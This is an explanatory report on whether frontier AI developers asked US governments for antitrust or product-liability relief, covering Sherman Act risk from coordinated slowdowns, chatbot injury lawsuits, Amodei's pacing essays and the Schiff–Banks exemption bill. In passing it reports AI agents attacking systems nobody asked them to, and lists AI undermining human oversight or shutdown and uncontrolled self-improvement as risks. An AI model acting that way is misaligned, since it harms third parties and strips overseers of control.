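# Have frontier AI developers asked governments for antitrust or product-liability relief?

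## What is antitrust relief, what is liability relief, and what counts as asking for it?

Frontier AI developers, or labs, are the companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law, so that rival labs could hold certain conversations about safety. Days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the government should not "give these labs a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Antitrust law governs how competitors deal with one another, while a liability exemption, as most people use the phrase, stops injured people from suing. Amodei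 and Bessent may therefore have meant different requests, or the same request in different words.

### Antitrust: two labs delay a release

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. The Supreme Court long ago limited this ban to unreasonable restraints. Read literally, it would also cover many ordinary business deals. For example, a guide from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says that two people who form a partnership restrain trade between themselves but may do so lawfully.

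Suppose two labs each plan to release a new model in March. Tests at both show that the models could help an amateur break into corporate networks, so the two chief executives agree to wait until June while their engineers build safeguards. Section 1 would not apply if either lab had waited on its own, because the offence is the agreement. Since they agreed, a court has to decide how to judge them.

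Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal per se, which means the plaintiff only has to prove the agreement and the defendants get no chance to justify it. Price-fixing is the best-known example, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that limits on output are another. An agreement to release nothing until June is, in form, a limit on output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts do not always treat output limits as illegal per se. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which Felstead quotes for the rule on output limits, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because a sports league cannot exist without some agreement among its teams, though it still ruled against the NCAA.

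The two labs would much prefer the rule of reason, but they could still lose under it. An engineers' society once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient with AI labs, since the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction.

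vLex's *A Primer On Antitrust Law Fundamentals* lists the Justice Department, the FTC, the states and private parties as those who can bring antitrust cases. Any of them could take the labs to court without the others' permission. The Justice Department can also prosecute criminal violations of the Sherman Act, which carry up to ten years in prison and fines of up to $1 million for a person and $100 million for a company. Under the statutory text on GovInfo, anyone whom a violation injures in "business or property" can sue for three times the loss, plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable lawyer's fee. Private plaintiffs can also ask for a court order to stop the conduct, as the FTC notes.

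If, to use invented numbers, 100,000 business customers each lost $10,000 because the better model arrived three months late, their combined loss would be $1 billion and the judgment, after trebling, would be $3 billion. In a similar real case, four consumers filed a class action on September 18, 2026 against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, alleging an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want treble damages and an injunction. A Justice Department promise not to take action against the labs would not have prevented this suit.

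### Liability for harm: a user follows a chatbot's advice

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to clear a blocked drain, mixes the two cleaners named in the answer, and breathes the resulting chlorine gas. The user's claim rests mainly on state law and has nothing to do with competition. There are two main ways to bring it.

In a negligence claim, the user has to show that the company owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the injury. The evidence concerns the company's conduct, such as whether its staff tested answers about household chemicals or ignored earlier complaints. In strict product liability, the central question is whether the product is defective, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame*. The company's conduct is not at issue, so it can be liable for a defect even if it was careful.

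For a chatbot, the defects that matter most are in the design or the warnings. One common test of a design is whether the maker could have adopted a reasonable alternative, which here might be a filter that catches dangerous mixtures before the answer reaches the user. Another test is based on what an ordinary customer would expect, and the plaintiffs in *Raine*, a suit against OpenAI, rely on it, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff would concede that chatbots make mistakes but argue that the company did too little to warn users about this one. A general notice that answers may contain errors might not be an adequate warning about chlorine gas.

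These tests developed around manufactured goods and fit AI models awkwardly. The law firm McGuireWoods asks whether a "safer" design of such a system just means a less effective one; a filter strict enough to block every bad answer about chemicals would also block many good ones. The firm also sees grounds for courts to impose a continuing duty to warn, because software companies keep updating products they have sold. Developers may argue that nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming, and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that this argument will appear in court.

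The drain example is invented, but people have filed similar suits. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A pastor alleges that the chatbot's medical advice led him to put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Both suits are in California state court, and their claims are so far unproven.

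Strict liability applies only to products, and it is unsettled whether an AI model is one. Cars and water heaters are typical products, but courts have generally declined to treat ideas as products. In a 2002 case where a family blamed video games and films for a killing, a federal appeals court held that the ideas in them were not products. The company could therefore argue that the chatbot's answer about drains consists of words, while the user could argue that the missing filter is a feature of the software.

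The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida suit over a teenager's death. In May 2025 the judge let the product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The National Law Review article treats the ruling as a finding that the chatbot was a product, whereas Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes that question as still open. The text of the order fits the first reading better, though only for design claims. But it was one trial judge's ruling on whether a case could proceed, and the parties settled before any appeal court could review it.

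Courts may never decide whether software in general is a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) finds that they now look at whether particular features work like the parts of a traditional product, which lets a plaintiff proceed without proving that all software is one. The next big test is in California, where a court has grouped twelve suits against OpenAI under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). That title does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI's filings there describe it as a "software based service", and if the court accepts that description, the strict liability claims will probably fail. The National Law Review reports that plaintiffs in this wave of cases also bring negligence claims. Those claims would not depend on whether the court accepts OpenAI's description.

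### Two meanings of "waiver of liability"

A company that breaks antitrust law is liable too. In the first example, the labs owe their customers $3 billion, and in the second, a single lab owes damages to a user with injured lungs. Lawyers call both obligations liability, so a "waiver of liability" could cancel either.

The two kinds of relief are easy to confuse. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described AI companies as seeking a broad "exemption from antitrust liability". Without the word "antitrust", most readers would think of injured users who cannot sue. But an antitrust exemption would not affect the claim over the chlorine gas, nor would a ban on injury suits affect the customers' $3 billion.

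A single clause could grant both antitrust and liability relief. If Congress provided that no company shall be liable "under any law" for acts done under an approved safety agreement, a court might apply that to competition claims and also to a user's claim that the agreed safeguards were defective. A proposal's label is therefore a poor guide to the relief it would give, which depends on which laws the clause overrides, for what conduct, and against which plaintiffs.

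An agency that grants an antitrust "waiver" is only declining to use its own power to sue. Customers can still sue for triple damages, a right that Congress created and only Congress can remove.

### Forms of relief, from weakest to strongest

Some forms of relief belong to one field of law, and others work in both.

1. Guidance is an agency's published account of how it reads the law. Felstead would like the Justice Department and the FTC to explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason, and the two agencies have since opened a public inquiry on collaboration among competitors. Guidance can reassure a cautious lawyer, but it does not bind courts or private plaintiffs.

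2. A business review letter concerns one proposed arrangement. The companies describe their plan, and the Justice Department replies with a statement of whether it intends to challenge it. The two labs would learn where federal enforcers stood before they delayed anything. Their customers could still sue.

3. A safe harbour protects a company that meets stated conditions. A state might, for example, bar strict liability claims against any lab that has published a safety plan and passed an outside audit. Everything depends on the conditions. If a lab can satisfy them with paperwork it would have produced anyway, the safe harbour comes close to immunity.

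4. A damages cap lets the plaintiff sue and win, but limits the payment. A rule that replaced triple damages with single damages would cut the judgment in the first example from $3 billion to $1 billion. For the injured user, a cap matters only if the harm exceeds it.

5. Preemption is the overriding of state law by federal law. Because most injury claims rest on state law, a federal statute that preempts them and offers no remedy of its own could leave the user with nowhere to go. Two details often decide the effect. A savings clause keeps named state laws or claims alive, and a private right of action lets the injured person, and not only the government, sue under the new federal law.

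6. Full immunity ends the claim however badly the company behaved. In competition law its nearest equivalent is a statutory exemption, which takes specified conduct outside the antitrust laws altogether.

The order is rough. For example, preemption of one minor state statute may be worth less to a company than a low cap on damages everywhere. Companies can also gain some legal safety without new relief. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes already give labs more room for joint safety work than talk of a waiver suggests.

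A legal duty can also act as relief. Felstead observes that if a statute required developers to stop work once a model crossed a specified danger threshold, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. A lab that asks for such a law is therefore asking for something that would lower its antitrust risk, though few people would call that a request for antitrust relief.

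### Degrees of asking

A public essay is the loosest way to ask, because it has no particular addressee and need not name a statute. In an essay outlining his plan, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support", which leaves open what the government should do. A policy framework can be specific enough for a legislator to start drafting from. Anthropic published one in June 2026, alongside another Amodei essay, and its proposals included mandatory testing for named risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

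A reply to a consultation is addressed to an agency with the power to act, and it usually carries the company's name and a date. Felstead reports that several submissions to the Justice Department and FTC inquiry favour protecting safety cooperation among labs. Testimony is also public, and legislators can press a vague witness. But an improvised answer may be less precise than the company's written position, so the two are worth comparing.

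When a company supports a bill it didn't write, its request is tied to a specific text. OpenAI, for instance, backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms from AI, as Bracken notes. Such support is strong evidence that a company accepts a clause but weaker evidence that it wanted the clause, since companies also support bills for the sake of other provisions. A draft that the company wrote and gave to legislators removes that doubt, because the company chose the words. Companies mostly share such drafts privately, so the public may have only a reporter's account of them.

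Lobbying through a trade group is the hardest kind to attribute to a particular company. The group's letter shows what the group wants, but not which members pushed for a sentence, objected to it, or never read it.

News reports often blur these differences. Law360 reported that AI companies had "approached" Congress and federal regulators, which could mean anything from making a phone call to submitting a finished draft. Other people's proposals also get attributed to the labs. Senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but that alone does not show that a lab requested it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explores how antitrust policy could allow cooperation between labs, but its proposals are the scholar's own.

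Labs also have a reason to ask quietly. Stan reports that the consumers in the September class action treat publicly asking whether coordination was lawful as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. If that argument works, a careful general counsel will advise against publishing another essay that raises the question. The lack of a public request is therefore only weak evidence that a company never made one.

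### Why a defence in court is not a request for relief

Like other companies that are sued, OpenAI has repeatedly defended itself in court. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, it asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, reported that in another case the company blamed a teenager's suicide on his misuse of ChatGPT. In both cases, OpenAI is arguing that it is not liable under existing law, and a judge can reject that argument after hearing the other side.

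A request for relief asks a legislature or an agency for a different rule in future cases. A court defense can have a similar practical effect. If the California court agreed that ChatGPT is a service, and appeal courts upheld the decision, every chatbot company in the state would gain protection from strict liability that might otherwise take years of lobbying to win. The filing is good evidence of what OpenAI would like the law to be, but it doesn't show that OpenAI asked anyone to change it.

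Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, shields online platforms from many claims over what their users post. A lab that asks Congress to extend section 230 to the output of chatbots is asking for liability relief, but a lab that cites it in a motion to dismiss is not, because it is relying on protection that it says Congress has already granted.

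## What have the labs asked for on antitrust?

Anthropic has made the clearest public request for antitrust relief. In September 2026, its chief executive asked the US government for a waiver for some conversations between rival labs. The same month, OpenAI reportedly asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal, then announced that it would start work without an exemption. The heads of Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed with Anthropic's proposals, which is much weaker than making a request.

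### Anthropic's 2023 comment

Anthropic raised antitrust with the government in June 2023, three years before Amodei's essay, when it responded to a consultation on AI accountability by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. It recommended, among other things, that regulators publish guidance on which kinds of safety collaboration within the industry are allowed under existing antitrust law.

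Anthropic asked for the weakest form of relief, and it asked the NTIA, which does not enforce antitrust law and could at most pass the idea on to the Justice Department and the FTC. Still, Anthropic asked a government body for a specific step in its own name, which is a firmer request than most of what the labs said in 2026. The comment is also some evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic took up antitrust only once it had a commercial lead to protect.

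Labs have reason to want guidance. Felstead lists joint safety testing, information sharing and pooling resources as ways labs could reduce catastrophic risks together, and warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter them even where the benefit is clear. The legal uncertainty grows as cooperation deepens. A lawyer would worry far less about two labs comparing published test methods than about them giving each other access to their next models. According to Lawfare, cooperation is on more doubtful legal ground when it requires access to a rival's unreleased models or proprietary safety research, and an agreement to pause development is a hard case.

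### The three steps of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. By "pacing" he meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, not that they should halt training. He set out three steps, which raise quite different antitrust questions.

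1. Embedded evaluators. Each lab would give a team from an outside organisation, such as the evaluator METR, the kind of ongoing access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and called on governments to require it of the other labs. A company that acts alone makes no agreement with a competitor, so this step needed no waiver.

2. Democratic coordination. Labs in democratic countries would agree on shared safety standards and also on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".

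3. Global coordination. The US and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. The parties here would be states, and section 1 of the Sherman Act is aimed at agreements between businesses.

The antitrust difficulty is therefore almost entirely in the second step, and mostly in its limits on the rate of progress. Competitors in many industries set safety standards together, but limiting progress is much closer to limiting output, which courts often condemn without hearing a justification.

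Amodei argued that a coordinated strategy would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is why labs would want to coordinate, since a lab that slows down alone may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. But the fear of losing customers also normally pushes companies to improve their products. Antitrust law exists to preserve that pressure, so a plaintiff's complaint would start with the protection from rivals that makes the plan workable for the labs.

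### What would the waiver cover?

Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes Amodei's request. He wrote that it would help if the US government mediated discussions between labs "or at least enable[d]" them. The government would not have to take part to enable them, but it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

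He addressed this to the US government as a whole, and in the quoted words he names neither an agency nor a statute. The word "issue" suggests he meant an act of the executive branch, since agencies issue waivers and Congress passes exemptions. If so, customers could still sue despite the waiver.

He wanted the waiver to cover conversations about safety. In the earlier example, two labs' tests show that their new models could help an amateur break into corporate networks. The waiver would cover a call in which the labs' engineers compare the test results, and probably a discussion of which safeguards work. It is much less clear that it would cover the chief executives' decision to hold both models back until June. That decision might come out of a conversation, but it is a separate act, and unlike the conversation, it costs customers money.

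Permission to talk would still be valuable. Plaintiffs rarely have a signed agreement, so they often ask a jury to infer one from contacts between rivals followed by matching behaviour. If engineers from two labs speak in February and both labs delay their releases in March, plaintiffs can cite the call as evidence of a conspiracy, even if each lab decided independently. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes the aim as letting competitors talk "without the conversations themselves becoming the legal problem".

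There is some reason to read the request as covering agreements between labs as well as talks. Amodei made it as part of a plan whose second step includes limits on progress, and talks that could never lead to an agreement would do little to bring about those limits. He also wrote that some useful "forms of coordination" would need government support, and coordination covers more than talking. But labs could use their talks to work out a proposal and then ask the government to make it binding. They would then need permission only to talk, because the law would impose the limits.

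The narrower reading fits Amodei's words better. He hoped for agreed limits and expected the government to help with them somehow, but the waiver he asked it to issue was for conversations. Law360 described a "broad exemption" that would let AI companies pursue a coordinated slowdown. Its summary names no company and may refer to a different approach, so it is weak evidence about what Anthropic wanted.

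An actual pause would need far more than talk. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic has written that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". These details make a pause more likely to hold, but they also make it look more like a detailed agreement between direct competitors about when to release products, which antitrust law might condemn. A waiver for "safety conversations" would not solve that problem unless it explicitly covered such agreements.

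The request also went only to the US government, although the second step covers labs in democratic countries generally. A US waiver would have no effect on European competition law. Constantin points out that the EU abolished individual exemptions for agreements in 2004, and that its only soft safe harbour since then for standards agreed between competitors concerns sustainability. Labs that sell in Europe would therefore have to judge for themselves whether their cooperation was lawful there.

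### Part 2: from permission to legislation

In September, Amodei described the second step as something companies would do with government support. On November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) summarised the same step as "democratic governments and industry work together to govern the pace of AI", which has government taking part in the coordination rather than just enabling it.

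Amodei's essay also outlines federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, tests and audits of models, evaluators embedded in the labs, a speed limit to keep recursive self-improvement from becoming complete, and measures to pace the frontier. A speed limit set by Congress would serve much the same purpose as an antitrust waiver, because the labs would be following a law rather than an agreement among themselves. It would also bind labs that did not want to cooperate. However, it would not help with conversations the labs want to have before Congress acts.

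Amodei has plainly changed his emphasis, but it is less certain whether he still wants the waiver. His summary of his September plan neither repeats the request nor withdraws it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) covers the five principles and several voluntary measures without mentioning a waiver. But a short news story can easily leave out a sentence about antitrust, so this is poor evidence that he dropped the idea.

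The voluntary measures show how much a lab can slow down without any relief. Lotz reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve its alignment. The company will also try out a 14-day wait after training each model that "advances the frontier", before it uses the model in research to make later models more capable. Anthropic decided on both measures by itself, but Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The further a lab falls behind by waiting, the more reason it has to want its rivals to slow down too.

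Part 2 also covers liability for harm, which is separate from the waiver. In a passage reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote that AI regulation should neither replace nor weaken existing tort liability, under which people can sue over injuries caused by negligence or defective products. He also rejected a safe harbour based on compliance alone: "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability." Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who regards Anthropic's safety standards as badly inadequate, strongly agreed with him on this point.

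By the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive had asked for a form of antitrust relief and had explicitly opposed weakening liability for harm. But he published his position on liability about two months after Bessent told Congress that the labs wanted a liability exemption, so it does not by itself establish what Anthropic was asking for in September.

### OpenAI: a question, then a decision not to wait

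OpenAI reportedly asked Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal. Whether that counts as asking for relief depends largely on who receives the question. A company that asks the Justice Department through the business review procedure is asking for relief, because a favourable answer is an assurance that lowers its risk. Members of Congress cannot give that assurance, but they can offer an opinion, press the agencies for an answer or write a new law, as some senators have tried to do.

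OpenAI's question to legislators is therefore best treated as evidence of interest in relief. It may have been the start of a request, since a company told by a sympathetic legislator that its plan would be illegal could naturally go on to ask for a change in the law. It may equally have been a way to find out whether Congress would object. It would count as a request for an exemption only if OpenAI proposed a change in the law, or at least invited one. By the same standard, Anthropic's 2023 comment counts as a request for guidance because it named the step Anthropic wanted regulators to take.

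Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied publicly to Amodei, apparently twice. In his first reply, on September 12, the day of the essay, he wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, according to Constantin. He added that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks.

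Altman's statement about antitrust seems to have come two days after the essay, which would be September 14. Stan gives that timing, relying on the complaint in the consumers' class action. Altman welcomed a "federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements", but Fortune quotes him as writing that OpenAI saw no "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation". He wrote that the company could "begin" the work of "providing this confidence" at once.

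Altman said that OpenAI could "begin" without an exemption, not that it would never need one or that every kind of coordination was already legal. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) loses some of this distinction by paraphrasing him as saying that the company did not need to wait before addressing AI safety. Amodei wanted a waiver for "certain kinds" of conversations, and Altman thought that some of the work could go ahead without one, so the two chief executives may not have disagreed at all.

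The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan. Lehane was describing what the companies were doing, though his statement is sometimes read together with Altman's post as saying that OpenAI needed no waiver. Altman made the remark about not waiting.

By Lehane's timing, Anthropic was already cooperating with two rivals several weeks before September 15, and so before its chief executive, Amodei, asked for a waiver in his essay. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's lawyers considered the existing work legally safe and wanted protection for something more sensitive. Or the labs may have gone ahead while unsure of their legal position. An outsider can't tell which without knowing what they discussed.

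The consumers who sued on September 18 take the second view. They reply to Amodei that no waiver exists, Congress has enacted no exemption and no agency compelled the companies to act. According to Stan, they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance, and they describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They say the decision to proceed without a waiver proves intent. They object to the companies coordinating without an exemption but, as Fortune notes, not to their asking for one.

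The complaint adds little about what the labs requested. Stan found that it cites only public statements by named executives and press reports, with no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. Its timeline is useful, but anyone can check the dates against the original posts. Whether the statements formed an agreement, as it alleges, is for a court to decide.

### Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Meta

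Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, responded to the essay by posting "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, also responded in agreement on September 12, according to Fortune. But the essay's request for an antitrust waiver was one of many proposals. Musk could have meant that the danger was real, that the labs should slow down, that outside evaluators were a good idea, or all of it. Such a reply commits a company to very little, and it would be unfair to record it as a request for a waiver.

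Google DeepMind's case is slightly different because Lehane named it as a partner in the earlier work. This shows that it was willing to cooperate with rivals before any waiver existed, but not that Google asked the government for permission. If anything, it suggests that Google's lawyers thought some cooperation was already lawful.

Fortune does not name executives from Microsoft or Meta among those who agreed with Amodei on September 12, and the consumers did not sue either company. Neither fact shows what the two companies may have told officials in private.

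Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but membership does not make a company a party to Anthropic's request. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the industry group in 2023 to promote safety research and information sharing, and Meta joined the following year. The labs in the group have therefore cooperated on some safety matters for about three years without a statutory exemption. This undercuts any claim that antitrust law forbids all safety cooperation, but it does not show whether the labs may agree to slow down.

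According to press reports, labs also want clarity about antitrust law before they share information on the copying of their models. A rival can partly copy a model by asking it many questions and training a cheaper system on the answers, a technique called distillation. Labs that shared information could spot the same culprit more quickly, but they would be pooling commercially sensitive information about customers and suspicious accounts.

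This differs from Amodei's request in what it protects. Copying can be a safety problem, because the copy may lack the original's safeguards, but it also threatens the labs' revenue. A waiver limited to "safety conversations" might not cover a discussion of how to stop copying. Wanting clarity also amounts, at most, to wanting guidance rather than a waiver. Unless a report identifies who asked which official for what, readers can't tell from it whether the companies asked for what they wanted.

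The table lists the requests together with the public statements that people might mistake for requests.

| Developer | Date | Request or statement | Addressee | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | June 2023 | Guidance on which safety collaboration existing antitrust law permits | NTIA | Comment on AI accountability |
| Anthropic | September 12, 2026 | "Narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" | US government; no agency named in the request | *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quoted by Fortune |
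| Anthropic | November 30, 2026 | Federal legislation on five principles, including speed limits | Public essay, aimed at federal lawmakers | *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Question whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal | Members of Congress | Press reports |
| OpenAI | September 14, 2026, by Stan's account | Welcomes a federal framework; sees no need to wait for an exemption | General public | Altman's post, quoted by Fortune |
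| OpenAI | September 15, 2026, by Stan's account | Confirms several weeks of work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind | General public | Lehane's statement |
| Google DeepMind | September 12, 2026 | Agrees with Amodei's proposals | General public | Hassabis's response, reported by Fortune |
| SpaceXAI | September 12, 2026 | "Dario is right" | General public | Musk's post, quoted by Constantin |

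## Which antitrust exemptions has Congress considered, and did the labs ask for them?

Members of Congress proposed an antitrust exemption for AI companies three times in the summer of 2026, and the three texts are drafts of one proposal. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered the first in June. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, filed the second on July 13 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. On July 23 they introduced the third as a standalone bill, which would let labs agree to delay their models as well as exchange information about threats. Google endorsed that bill, but there is little evidence that any lab requested it.

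### Three drafts of one proposal

Latta's draft, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have changed what was apparently the House's defence bill. The Rules Committee decides which amendments reach a vote of the full House. In July the House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe several of the bill's AI provisions, none of which is an antitrust exemption. Their list may be incomplete, but they also cover the Banks–Schiff bill, so they would probably have noticed an exemption in the defence bill.

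The Congressional Record for July 13, published by GovInfo, prints the Senate version as amendment 6561, with the note "ordered to lie on the table". In the Senate, this means only that the sponsors have filed the amendment and may call it up later, not that it was defeated.

Gold reported in September that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. Photographs of Banks and Schiff head the article, so it almost certainly concerns their amendment. The Record shows only that they filed it, so any agreement to include it was reached elsewhere, perhaps among the senators managing the bill. In Gold's headline, senators "sought" to add the exemption, which suggests it was later dropped. Consumers who sued the labs on September 18 wrote that Congress had still enacted no exemption.

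The July 23 bill is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105, 2026). Its House companion, H.R. 9914, has six Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Both bills went to judiciary committees, according to PolicySoup's *Establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (Senate) and *To establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (House).

### Would it permit a joint slowdown?

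The bill protects companies that exchange information or assistance about an AI security risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one lab could lend another its engineers. The bill also protects companies that "coordinate or enter into agreements" to reduce such a risk by delaying or limiting the development, training, testing, evaluation, release, deployment or use of AI.

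Both clauses apply only to six risks:

- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or an entity under their control, steals, distils, weaponises or develops AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone build or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.
- AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee it or shut it down.
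- AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
- AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates one of these risks or benefits one of the four countries.

The bill would therefore permit a joint slowdown if the companies' purpose was to reduce a risk on the list. The two labs in the earlier example, whose models could help an amateur break into corporate networks, could cite the risk of offensive cyber weapons. They could write to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, describing the danger and the proposed delay, and then hold both models until June without waiting for a reply. The bill sets no limit on the length of a delay. An agreement to slow down so that workers had time to find new jobs would not qualify, because unemployment is not on the list.

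Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes a less obvious use for an exemption. A lab can make distillation harder by first releasing a new model only to trusted partners. But if a rival sells a comparable model to everyone, Chinese labs can copy that one instead, so the precaution works only if the leading labs take it together. Labs might also want to give the government more than 30 days with a model before release, but hesitate to do so alone.

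The defence amendment is less clear about whether companies may agree to a delay. Like Latta's draft, it protects companies that "provide or exchange information or assistance" in order to coordinate one. Read literally, that covers the call between the two chief executives but not an agreement they reach on it. Yet the same clause requires companies to notify the government of the "proposed coordinated delay", which would be odd if the delay itself remained illegal, so a court could rule either way. The bill removed the doubt ten days later by adding the word "agreements". The amendment's wording is closer to the waiver for "safety conversations" that Amodei requested in September, while the bill goes further than his wording.

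| | Latta's amendment, June 18 | Schiff–Banks amendment, July 13 | Schiff–Banks bill, July 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of threat information | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Joint delay | Protects exchanges that coordinate a delay | Protects exchanges that coordinate a delay | Protects agreements to delay |
| Notice before a delay | Attorney General and FTC | Attorney General | Head of the Antitrust Division |
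| How the government can intervene | Attorney General or FTC finds bad faith or unreasonable anticompetitive acts | Attorney General makes the same finding | Attorney General asks a court for an injunction |
| Exclusion of price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts | Information clause only | Information clause only | Information clause only |
| Expiry date | None | None | None |
| Known outcome | No sign of it in accounts of the House bill | Reportedly "secured", then apparently dropped | Referred to committee |

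### Conditions and exclusions

The bill's exemption is an affirmative defence, so it would not block a lawsuit at the outset. The customers in the example could still sue and prove the agreement. The labs would then have to show, as more likely than not, that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk. The U.S. Senate text counts a purpose as exclusive when no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action served other ends. The labs would owe nothing if they succeeded and face the full $3 billion if they failed. A single internal email welcoming reduced competition could badly weaken their defence.

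Companies that receive information must also use it for security and set up reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. For example, if a rival reported a weakness in its own model, the lab that received the report could not pass it to its sales department.

The bill's exclusions for price-fixing, market allocation, monopolisation, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information apply only to the information clause. The bill has no exclusion for output or release dates, since those are the subject of the delay clause. Senator Jim Banks's office says in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) that the legislation "explicitly prohibits" price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts. That is accurate for the information clause. For the delay clause, it is accurate for price-fixing, because setting a price is not a way of delaying or limiting AI,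 but doubtful for boycotts. Labs that jointly refused to serve a company they suspected of distillation would be limiting the use of AI, and the clause might protect them if they gave notice and proved their purpose.

Government oversight got weaker from draft to draft. Under Latta's text, the labs would lose their protection if the Attorney General or the FTC determined that they were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The July amendment dropped the FTC. Under the bill, the Attorney General has to seek an injunction in court. The court can grant one if the labs fail to prove their defence, or if they prove it but the delay would probably increase AI security risks overall, for instance by letting a Chinese lab catch up. Labs would find this court process easier to plan around than a power to withdraw the exemption after the fact.

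Notices to the Justice Department would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and officials could use them only to seek an injunction. Customers might therefore never learn from the government that the labs had agreed on a delay.

All three drafts reach only antitrust law, so they would leave injury claims such as the one over chlorine gas untouched.

### Three older laws

Senator Adam Schiff's office writes in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) that the legislation "tracks" the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The information clause does track that law, but the delay clause has no counterpart in it.

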